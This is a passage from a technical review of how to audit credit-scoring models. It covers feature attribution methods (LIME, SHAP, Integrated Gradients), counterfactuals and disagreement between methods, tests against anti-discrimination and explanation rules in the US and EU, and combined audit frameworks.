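LIME's attributions also need not add up to the score. With equal weights, the fitted linear model gives the first applicant 65 points instead of 70. Lundberg and Lee trace this to LIME's weights and penalty, which the user chooses by rule of thumb. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling of variations makes the result uncertain. An auditor should therefore report how well the local model fits, broken down by group, because *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites evidence that explanations of neural networks are often more faithful for some groups than for others.

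### Integrated Gradients

An auditor with access to a neural network's gradients can use them instead of thousands of queries. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. On its own it can be misleading, because a feature may have a large effect that levels off before the feature reaches its current value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1.

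Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference point x′, called the baseline, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In Sarpong and Commey's example, the integral gives the full 0.993. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), the method's developers found that 20 to 300 points bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

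The lender's formula accepts values between 0 and 1, so the method applies to its score. With a baseline of 0 for every feature, the applicant who scores 70 gets 30 for the missed payment, 20 for debt and 10 for the district. With a baseline of 0.5 for every feature, the results are 17.5, 12.5 and 5, the same as the Shapley values. The method cannot explain the lender's yes-or-no decision or the output of a decision tree, because both jump at thresholds and have a gradient of zero everywhere else.

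Integrated Gradients was also presented as the only method of its kind that satisfies a list of reasonable requirements. Researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then proved uniqueness under four other sets of requirements. None of these results determines which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which changing the baseline from zero to average values reversed the sign of most features' attributions for the same model and input.

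### The background distribution

The background distribution is the set of reference cases from which SHAP fills in the features that the auditor has not revealed. Changing it changes what the applicant is compared with. For the applicant who scores 40:

| Background | Average score | M | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 35 | 12.5 | −12.5 | 5 |
| Residents of K | 40 | 12.5 | −12.5 | 0 |
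| Accepted applicants | 22 | 20 | −8 | 6 |
| One applicant with M, D and P all 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Every row is a correct set of Shapley values. However, if the lender used only residents of K as the background, every resident's explanation would show zero for the district. Each explanation would accurately compare a resident with their neighbours, but it would be useless for finding out whether the lender penalizes the neighbourhood.

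*RelShap* (2026), by contrast, calls the effect of the reference data negligible. That claim concerns the choice between the training data and the full dataset, which normally have much the same distribution, and the paper accepts that heavily skewed reference data can distort the results. The main concern for an auditor is reference data that represents a different population, such as one branch's customers or last year's approvals.

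Sometimes a special background is appropriate. To explain why a lender refused someone, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses people who passed as the background, since their records show what a successful application looks like. It also warns that the Shapley formula does not determine which of those people to use. Its features are grouped into blocks, and a high attribution for the revolving credit block does not reveal whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. The auditor therefore needs to record both the background and how the features were grouped.

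### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the auditor must also decide whether filled-in values should depend on the revealed ones. An interventional calculation draws the filled-in values from the background regardless of the revealed ones, while a conditional calculation draws them only from cases that match the revealed features.

Suppose everyone in district K, and nobody else, applies through one branch office, and each record includes the branch although the lender's formula ignores it. The interventional calculation still gives the district 5 points and the branch zero. The conditional calculation gives each 2.5 points, because either one reveals the other.

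Suppose the lender rewrites the formula to add ten points for the branch instead of the district. The same people receive the same penalty. The district's interventional attribution falls to zero and the branch's becomes 5, while their conditional attributions stay at 2.5 each. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination can therefore use interventional attributions to see which input the formula uses, and conditional ones to see which inputs carry the information behind the score.

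Interventional calculations query the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, as permutation importance does. Conditional calculations require estimates of how all the features depend on one another, which are difficult to get when there are many features. Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional TreeSHAP by default for tabular data and discussing the conditional version when two columns are closely related by design.

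Readers cannot tell from the name "SHAP" which version of the Shapley value an auditor has used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, but KernelSHAP approximates them by assuming that the features are independent. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions that differ only in how they fill in missing features. The explanations made people reviewing risk cases, including professional fraud analysts, more confident, but no version made them more accurate.

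### Explaining the score or the decision

The attributions so far divide the lender's score. An auditor can instead explain the decision by treating "decline" as 1 and "accept" as 0. The average is then 0.375, because the lender declines three of the eight kinds of applicant.

| Output explained | Applicant | M | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Score 70 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Score | Score 40 | 12.5 | −12.5 | 5 |
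| Decision | Score 70 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Decision | Score 40 | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.29 |

The district adds 5 points to both applicants' scores but changes the decision only for the second, whom the lender would accept outside K. The lender would decline the first at any address, since the score outside K would be 60. The district's attribution for the decision reflects this difference, at 0.08 for the first applicant and 0.29 for the second, but its attribution for the score does not. Averaged over all eight cases, the district and debt have equal attributions for the decision, at 0.125 each, although debt counts for twice as much in the score.

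The first applicant's district still has an attribution of 0.08, even though moving house would not change the decision. Shapley values average a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be revealed, including orders where the district is revealed before the applicant's debt and still affects the result. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that changing the feature would change the decision.

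In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) constructed more extreme cases. In one, the feature with the largest attribution for the score, 10 points out of 22, never affects the decision. In another, changing a feature with zero attribution for the decision reverses the outcome.

If a model produces a probability, the auditor also has to choose a scale. Delaunay describes a case with two pieces of evidence that support the same answer. Removing one lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, which makes it look unimportant. On the log-odds scale, which stretches out probabilities close to 0 or 1, the value falls from 4.5 to 2.8. But log-odds are further removed from the model's final decision than probabilities are, a drawback that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes in discussing LIME.

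The meaning of an attribution depends on the auditor's settings. Here, "the district contributed 5 points" means that the district moved this applicant's score 5 points from the average of all applicants, with the other features filled in independently. Readers can't check the finding if the report leaves out those settings.

### Counterfactual explanations and anchors

Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual explanation, such as the lender's letter about the missed payment, identifies a set of inputs that would reverse the decision if changed together. Under Fernández-Loría and colleagues' definition, the set has no unnecessary members. The applicant who scores 40 has two such explanations, since changing either the missed payment or the district is enough. For the applicant who scores 70, the two explanations are the missed payment alone and the pair of debt and district. Debt and district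 have equal attributions for that second decision, but those numbers don't show that changing only one of them would not reverse it.

The counterfactual approach can produce several explanations for one decision. Using data from the lending platform Lending Club, Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a lender that refused anyone with more than a 23% estimated chance of default. They found six counterfactual explanations for one refused loan. SHAP gave a single ranking, with the loan amount at the top, but did not show whether a smaller loan would have been enough for approval. The auditor still has to choose replacement values for the features, which in this study were the averages.

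An anchor is a rule that fits the applicant and keeps the decision the same, always or nearly always, whatever the other features are. The two exact rules from the previous section, "missed payment and high debt" and "missed payment and district K", are both anchors for the applicant who scores 70. Only the second is an anchor for the applicant who scores 40, because the first doesn't fit that applicant.

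### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They rarely compared the numbers themselves, which they knew were on different scales.

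Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on a German credit dataset, which has twenty features instead of seven, and worse still on text. On images, KernelSHAP and LIME almost agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input.

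They also asked 25 researchers and engineers which explanation they would rely on when two conflicted. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods measure different things. In the tabular tests, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The first two measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, while the other two estimate how much each input contributed. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods use the same settings. They suggest checking first that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then that they use the same background and treat missing features alike, and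 finally how much of the difference is sampling error. The comparison between LIME's 10 points for the district and SHAP's 5 would fail the second check.

Hwang and colleagues later found that SHAP can also give different explanations for the same model and applicant when only the random sample of 100 background cases changes. In one example, where the model confidently predicted a bad credit risk, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. Summarizing the background into clusters made the results more stable, but sometimes moved them far from those obtained with the full background. Stability alone is therefore a poor reason to trust an explanation, and an auditor should report the spread over several runs.

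Attributions can also depend on how a feature is recorded. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands while keeping the classifier fixed. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% kept the same predicted class and had a large change in their SHAP attributions. LIME's attributions for age changed by more than their ordinary run-to-run variation in only two of six tests, mainly because that variation was so large.

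Attribution methods can agree without being accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for a developer to adjust, while training a model, how much the methods disagree. They may then agree because the developer trained the model to make them agree. Which method is more accurate can also depend on the data. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, found that LIME ranked features more accurately than SHAP on data with a linear pattern and less accurately on the rest.

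An auditor with a specific suspicion can often avoid the problem by testing the model directly. To find out whether the lender would have accepted someone at a different address, the auditor can submit the same application twice and change only the district. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also supports direct testing. It proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, inferring such answers from SHAP or Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing. Attributions are more useful earlier, when the auditor does not yet know that the district is worth testing.

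## Checking a model against laws and internal rules

An auditor can check whether a lender's decision depends on the applicant's address by submitting the same application with two different districts. To determine whether the lender may use the address, the auditor also needs a rule, and most written rules are too vague to test as they stand. For example, the lender's credit policy might include the sentence "An applicant's address must not influence lending decisions."

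The auditor first has to decide what "influence" means. If it means any change in the score, the lender breaks the rule for every resident of district K, because K always adds ten points. If it means a change in the decision, the lender breaks the rule only for residents with a missed payment and low debt. The auditor also has to choose a sample, which could be all eight kinds of applicant, last year's applications or a set of invented ones. The test also needs a threshold, such as no changed decisions at all or changes in at most 1% of cases. The auditor should write these choices down before running the test, because someone who has already seen the results can often find a definition under which the model passes.

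### Forbidden influence

Some rules forbid a feature from affecting the outcome. To test such a rule, the auditor changes only that feature and compares the model's decisions before and after. The lender's eight kinds of applicant form four pairs that differ only in district.

| Applicant | Score outside K | Score in K | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, low debt | 10 | 20 | No |
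| No missed payment, high debt | 20 | 30 | No |
| Missed payment, low debt | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| Missed payment, high debt | 60 | 70 | No |

The decision changes in one pair out of four, so the lender fails if the threshold is zero.

This test is much better than a surrogate at finding a rare rule, because the auditor sets the district and does not have to wait for applicants from K. Even if only 1% of applicants lived in K, the auditor could take 1,000 applications from elsewhere, change the address on each to K, and see about 250 acceptances turn into refusals. The sample must still include people for whom the feature matters. If only 1% of applicants had a missed payment and low debt, a random sample of 100 would include none of them more than a third of the time. The auditor would need about 300 applications for a 95% chance of including at least one.

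### Group outcomes

Other rules compare results for whole groups, usually by a ratio of approval rates. The lender approves 50% of applicants in K and 75% of those outside it, a ratio of 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so the lender fails this test too. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to publish similar ratios but does not set a minimum.

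The result can depend on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If the lender approved 95% of applicants outside K and 85% of those inside, the approval ratio would be 0.89, which passes comfortably. But the lender would refuse residents of K three times as often as everyone else.

The 0.67 ratio is exact because it covers every kind of applicant in known proportions. An auditor who found the same approval rates in a sample of 100 applications from each area would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.84. That range includes 0.8, so the auditor should conclude that the sample is too small. With 200 applications from each area, the upper end would drop to 0.78, and the auditor could report a failure.

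### Required direction

A rule may also require monotonicity, meaning that a feature can push the output in only one direction. For example, the lender could sensibly require that a missed payment or high debt never lower the risk score. To check this, the auditor takes the four kinds of applicant without a missed payment, adds a missed payment to each, and compares the scores, then does the same for high debt. A missed payment raises the score by 20 or 40 points and high debt raises it by 10 or 30, so the lender passes all eight comparisons.

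A chart of average effects cannot replace these comparisons. Suppose a coding mistake turned the 20 extra points for having both problems into a deduction of 15. High debt would then add 10 points for people with no missed payment and subtract 5 for people with one. The partial dependence for high debt would still be positive 2.5 points, even though the lender would be rewarding people who had missed a payment for also having high debt.

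Numerical features have too many pairs to test them all. Some training software lets developers fix the direction of a feature's effect while building the model, which guarantees that direction for every input.

### Required reasons

When a lender has to explain a refusal, it must give the real reasons. Suppose the lender's letters cite only the missed payment. That reason is true for all three kinds of refused applicant, since the lender would have accepted each of them without the missed payment. To look for omissions, the auditor takes the facts the letter leaves out and changes them one at a time.

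The applicant who scores 40 would have been approved in a different district, and the applicant outside K who scores 60 would have been approved with lower debt, but their letters omit these facts. For the applicant who scores 70, neither change alone would have led to approval. The letters therefore pass for one of the three kinds of refusal. A stricter test would fail the last letter too, because changing both debt and district would have reversed that decision.

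Lenders can also use attribution tools to choose the reasons in their letters, in which case the reasons depend on the tool's settings. For example, if the SHAP background contained only residents of district K, the district would never appear as a reason in a letter to someone from K. The auditor should therefore test the stated reasons against the model itself rather than the tool that produced them.

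### Passing one check and failing another

Each check measures something different, so passing one is little evidence of passing the others. Two changes to the example show this. In the first, the lender replaces the district in its formula with the branch office that serves only K, as in the earlier discussion of correlated features. In the second, the lender keeps the original formula, but only 25% of K's residents have missed a payment, compared with 50% elsewhere.

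| Check | Original case | Branch replaces district | Fewer missed payments in K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change with the district | 1 of 4: fail | 0 of 4: pass | 1 of 4: fail |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.67: fail | 0.67: fail | 1.00: pass |
| Scores that move the wrong way | 0 of 8: pass | 0 of 8: pass | 0 of 8: pass |
| Kinds of refusal with an omitted reason | 2 of 3: fail | 2 of 3: fail | 2 of 3: fail |

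Adding the branch to the formula lets the lender pass the test for forbidden influence while treating everyone the same as before. In the last column, approval rates are equal even though the lender still counts an address in K against people, because residents of K have better payment records and the ten points cancel out that advantage.

Fixing one failure can also cause another. If residents of K missed payments more often than others, a lender that ignored the district would approve them at a lower rate. It could equalize the approval rates by giving K's residents lower risk scores or a higher risk threshold, but then the district would influence decisions again. Testing can't determine which rule takes priority, so somebody has to decide.

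### When the district stands in for a protected attribute

Suppose that members of one ethnic group make up 90% of K's residents and 10% of residents elsewhere, and that missed payments and high debt are equally common in all groups. The lender would approve 52.5% of the group's members and 72.5% of other applicants. The ratio is 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the group made up 70% of K and 30% of the other areas, the ratio would be 0.85 and the same formula would pass.

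A test for forbidden influence cannot detect either situation, since ethnicity is not an input. Whether the ten points are illegal depends on whether the law prohibits only intentional discrimination, called disparate treatment, or also disparate impact, where a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without a legitimate justification. The ratio of 0.72 would be the start of a case under a disparate-impact rule, and the lender could respond that the district predicts repayment. If the law covers only disparate treatment, the ratio is at most a clue to the lender's intent.

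### US lending rules after July 2026

US lending law has just shifted its focus from the effects of lending decisions to the intentions behind them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the main statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, through rules called Regulation B. Since 1977, those rules had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB removed it in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective July 21, 2026. A 2025 presidential order had already made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

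The CFPB argues mainly from the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that contain phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and has no such phrase. The agency also worried that fear of liability might lead lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies. The same conflict arises when a lender adjusts K's scores to equalize approval rates.

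Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Some critics replied that Congress chose "on the basis of" shortly after the Supreme Court used those words to describe disparate impact in employment. They could also cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Many added that the effects test was an important tool for finding discrimination as lenders adopted AI. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued over the rule in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027.

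For now, a ratio of 0.72 does not by itself show a breach of Regulation B. A neutral criterion is still illegal if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to disadvantage a protected group. The ten points for K would therefore be illegal if the lender added them to keep an ethnic group out, but not if it added them only because residents of K repaid less often. Two lenders with these different motives could have exactly the same model, so an auditor could not tell them apart by querying it and would need emails, design documents or interviews.

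Group outcomes still matter because disparate-impact liability survives under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under state law (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that lenders may also keep monitoring group outcomes for their own compliance. This can include proxy analysis, which estimates applicants' race or sex from data such as names and addresses. But the CFPB itself has stopped looking for disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a report to Congress that spring in which the agency wrote that it now focused on direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

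The amended commentary to Regulation B also contains two rules that an auditor can test almost as written. A statistically sound credit scoring system may not use any protected characteristic except age as a variable, which an auditor with white-box access can check from the list of inputs. The system may use age, but it may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. To test this required-direction rule, the auditor can resubmit elderly applicants' records with younger ages and check that no applicant gets a better result. The commentary also requires lenders to revalidate a scoring system often enough to meet recognized statistical standards, which an auditor would have to turn into a number of months.

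### Reasons for refusal in US law

Regulation B also requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. Lenders must state the "principal reason(s)" and accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB advised lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons were inaccurate. In May 2025 it withdrew an earlier circular about complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). But the regulation itself requires accurate reasons, and the April 2026 amendments did not change that requirement.

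The auditor has to decide which factors count as "principal". A lender doesn't have to list every factor, so a letter can omit a minor one and still comply. For the applicant who scores 40, the district supplied 10 of the 30 points above the minimum score and was enough to cause the refusal. Omitting it would be hard to defend under any reasonable cut-off for "principal". The case for mentioning the district is weaker for the applicant who scores 70, who would have had to change something else as well to be approved.

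### The right to an explanation in the EU

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which is more than a list of reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted those words in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had relied on one of the company's automated assessments to refuse a customer a contract worth €10 a month.

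According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. Sending the customer an algorithm is not enough. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

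The lender could not meet this standard by sending applicants its formula. It could tell the applicant who scores 40 that the missed payment and the district both raised the score, and that a change in either would have led to approval. The words "actually applied" also make it risky to explain decisions with a surrogate. The short rule "decline if M and D" does not cover this applicant, who has low debt, so it would imply approval when the lender declined the application.

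It is less clear whether standard explanation software meets the GDPR's requirements. To investigate this, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, contacted about thirty legal experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. They received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The participants played legal advisers at a fictional bank that used a random forest to refuse loans.

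Every participant saw a global SHAP chart, which ranked the features across the whole model. Each also saw two of three explanations of a single refusal:

- a local SHAP chart;
- two counterfactual examples from a program called DiCE;
- a pair of if-then rules from a program called LORE, one for the actual decision and one for the opposite decision.

They judged these explanations for two customers, one whom the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one whom it had rated wrongly. Whether the rating was correct had little effect on their answers.

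None of the methods clearly satisfied the experts. They found global SHAP the least useful, because it contained nothing about the individual customer. They were evenly split on whether local SHAP would help a customer contest a refusal, but strongly doubted that it would help anyone verify that the decision was lawful and fair. A small majority thought the DiCE examples suitable for contesting a decision, though not for checking its lawfulness. Ratings of LORE varied the most, from no help at all to very helpful. Many experts wanted plain text alongside the charts, and some wanted a justification of why the bank considered a factor, which none of these methods can supply.

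Nine experts are too few to settle whether a method complies with the GDPR, and only four of them saw LORE. State and colleagues warn against reading the results that way. The study is more useful for distinguishing between contesting a decision and checking its lawfulness. The experts slightly preferred DiCE for contesting a decision, which fits the Court's remark about how different data would change the result. Their doubts about using explanations to check lawfulness are also reasonable. Even a perfect explanation of one refusal doesn't let a customer check group outcomes, because it contains no approval rates and no comparison with how the bank treats other people.

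### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act will add duties for companies that build or use high-risk systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. These duties cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act a week before. National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and employment, now start on December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the start date for AI built into products such as medical devices.

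The Act also includes a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on a high-risk system's output, but the postponement's effect on this right is harder to determine. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* identifies the postponed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while the right is in Article 86, in another chapter. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right does not apply to any system until those rules take effect. An applicant in the EU would have a stronger case under the GDPR, which the postponement does not affect.

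### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors, unlike applicants, are concerned with whether a bank understands its own models well enough to rely on them. In the United States, the current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, April 2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. It covers the checks a bank should make before and during a model's use, including whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, known as conceptual soundness. The guidance says that examining the theory behind a model is not always practical, and lists interpretability measures and comparisons with other models as alternatives. A bank can therefore use surrogates and attributions in its review, although the guidance does not specify a method or a minimum fidelity.

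The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks have to set their own performance thresholds and investigate when a model's results stay outside them, so an auditor who wants a pass mark will usually find it in the bank's internal policy.

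In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from several countries, including the US guidance that SR 26-2 has since replaced, and found that only a couple mentioned explainability. Most implied it, for example by expecting directors to understand a model or independent validators to judge its soundness. These expectations are hard to meet for a deep neural network because nobody can conclusively trace its output to particular combinations of inputs.

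Explanation methods only partly fill the gap. Their explanations may misrepresent the model even when they look plausible, change sharply after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider population. There is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, so a supervisor who receives a SHAP chart has no agreed standard for rejecting it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so even an accurate account of a complex model may be too long for a supervisor to use.

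The usual practice of matching scrutiny to risk makes the problem worse. A model that nobody can explain is likely to get a high risk rating, which brings more frequent and intensive checks, so the guidelines require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

Banks may know even less about models they buy. In a UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from outside suppliers. For such models, the 2011 US guidance allowed banks to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which tests how outputs respond to changed inputs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and requires banks to treat any third-party model they do not fully understand as unfit for use.

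Language models are harder to check because their output can vary even when the input stays the same. If a bank used one to assess loan applications, an auditor could conclude little from changing the district in an application once and getting a different answer. The auditor would have to submit each version many times and compare how often the model recommended refusal.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that regulators may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks add safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest restricting complex AI to certain types of risk or setting a floor under the results. A supervisor can verify that a bank has applied a floor without understanding the model. Explanations are harder to replace when the question is whether a lender may refuse someone because of an address. They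 also summarize a paper by insurance supervisors that recommends considering a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. Using a simpler model would be easy for a credit score based on three facts.

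## Combining the layers into one audit

An auditor who combines surrogates, feature attributions and policy checks has to decide when to use each one and what to do if their results conflict. Published designs mostly address the first question. Their developers have usually tested the parts separately, if at all, so there is little direct evidence of how well the combinations work.

### Dividing the work between methods

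The simplest way to combine methods is to use each one for a different task. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* proposes a fraud-detection design that uses SHAP for routine decisions, counterfactuals for disputed ones and periodic surrogates for compliance records. The paper bases this division on ratings of each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as fidelity and efficiency, which it combines into three scores. The compliance score, for example, is 60% auditability and 40% traceability. Rule extraction is rated 5 on both, so it scores 5, compared with 3.4 for SHAP and 2.4 for counterfactuals. Counterfactuals score highest for ordinary users and SHAP for developers.

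The marks come from published research and expert judgement rather than measurement, because the design is for a "representative system profile" and not a fraud system that a bank runs. A fixed mark also describes fidelity poorly. Rule extraction gets 4 out of 5, but "decline if M and D" has 100% fidelity to the lender's model outside district K and 75% inside it. The researchers also acknowledge that fraudsters adapt to the model, so SHAP rankings and surrogates can both go out of date.

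Tiwari (2026) built and tested more of the combination in *CredWise*, a research prototype that helps a human reviewer assess loan applications. It predicts the probability of default, uses SHAP to list the features that raised or lowered that probability, retrieves relevant passages from the lending policy, and queries a database for context such as the average predicted risk. The retrieved passages never change the predicted probability. The reviewer sees model evidence, policy evidence and analytical evidence separately, which makes it harder to mistake generated text for a prediction or a rule.

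Tiwari tested most of these components separately. The best retrieval method ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 queries, and the component that directs requests to tools chose correctly in 43 of 45 cases. Tiwari tried the complete package on only one applicant, to check that it contained the expected items in a valid form.

Retrieving a policy does not establish whether a decision complies with it. Suppose CredWise showed a reviewer the refusal of an applicant from district K next to the sentence "An applicant's address must not influence lending decisions." The reviewer would still have to find out whether the address had influenced the refusal.

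### Comparing one layer with another

Some designs use one explanation to check another. Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu (2026), in *Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks*, do this automatically. Their system, ExCYDER, detects attacks on the networks that connect solar panels, batteries and other small energy sources. For each alert, it compares SHAP values with the model's decision path, which is the sequence of conditions that led to the alert. The comparison has three components:

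- overlap, which measures how many features on the path are also among the top SHAP features;
- direction, which measures whether the SHAP values push the same way as the conditions on the path;
- coverage, which measures how much of the total SHAP importance belongs to the shared features.

ExCYDER marks an alert as verified if the combined score reaches 50%. In a seven-minute simulation with 121 malicious events, the average score was 44.6% and 54.5% of alerts (66 of 121) passed. Popoola and colleagues do not report whether the other 55 were more likely to be false alarms. Nearly all of them were probably real attacks, because more than 99% of the model's alerts had been correct in earlier tests. If so, the check would have sent dozens of correct alerts to an analyst for extra review.

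A path and SHAP values can differ even when both are accurate. A decision tree could refuse the lender's applicant who scores 70 after checking only the missed payment and the debt. SHAP also gives the district 5 of the 35 points above the average score, so the path's coverage would be 86%. Even a perfect match would not show that the decision was right, because the path and the SHAP values describe the same model.

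De Palma, Di Maria and colleagues at the Italian bank UniCredit instead compare two attribution methods in *Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* (2025), a framework for internal auditors. The auditor first ranks features by their average SHAP values across the whole population. Then, for a particular group, such as customers with unusual data, the auditor counts how often each feature is among LIME's top five. If the two rankings match, De Palma and colleagues consider the explanations reliable for that group.

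They report introducing this comparison in a real audit, but their published figures come from a model they built with a public German credit dataset of 1,000 records. In that example, both methods ranked the same five features in the same order. The lender in district K would also pass, because average SHAP values and LIME with equal weights both rank missed payments first, debt second and the district third, for residents of K and for everyone else. This match is irrelevant to whether the lender may use the district at all.

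In *A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models Using Explainability Methods*, Bhaumik, Dey and Kayal audited a type of logistic regression, so they could compare the explanations with each feature's contribution calculated from the model's coefficients. SHAP gave a different sign for 3% to 9% of contributions, depending on the region, and LIME for about 60%. Some of these differences may not be errors, because a coefficient multiplied by a feature's value measures a contribution relative to zero, while attribution methods often use a different reference point. The paper leaves the effect of the background data for later work.

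### Audit programmes with pass marks

The UniCredit framework goes beyond the model, with tables of tests for governance, model design, validation, and use and monitoring. An auditor might check who is responsible for the model, train a simpler one to see whether the original's complexity is worthwhile, and compare results in production with those in development. De Palma and colleagues illustrate several of the statistical tests on the German credit data, but the tables are a proposal.

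Their fairness test shows why a passing result needs careful reading. It groups borrowers by predicted risk and compares the default rates of men and women within each group. In the higher-risk group, 60.6% of men and 68.1% of women defaulted. The difference was not statistically significant, but that is too little evidence for De Palma and colleagues' conclusion that the model is fair. With 264 men and 144 women in the group, the true default rate for women could plausibly be from 2 percentage points below the men's rate to 17 above it. The test also covers all 1,000 records, including the 800 on which they trained the model. In a footnote, they advise checking whether a small sample could have hidden a difference, but they do not do so in the example.

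Bhaumik and colleagues, writing when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, turn each indicator into a red, amber or green rating. They tested the ratings on a model of insurance claims that used 1,338 records. The model was green for accuracy and for the ratio of favourable predictions between men and women, which was 0.89. But it was red for the average gap between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates, which was between 0.28 and 0.50 depending on the region. The framework counts anything above 0.2 as red. An auditor who used only one of these two fairness indicators could have reported green or red, depending on which one they chose.

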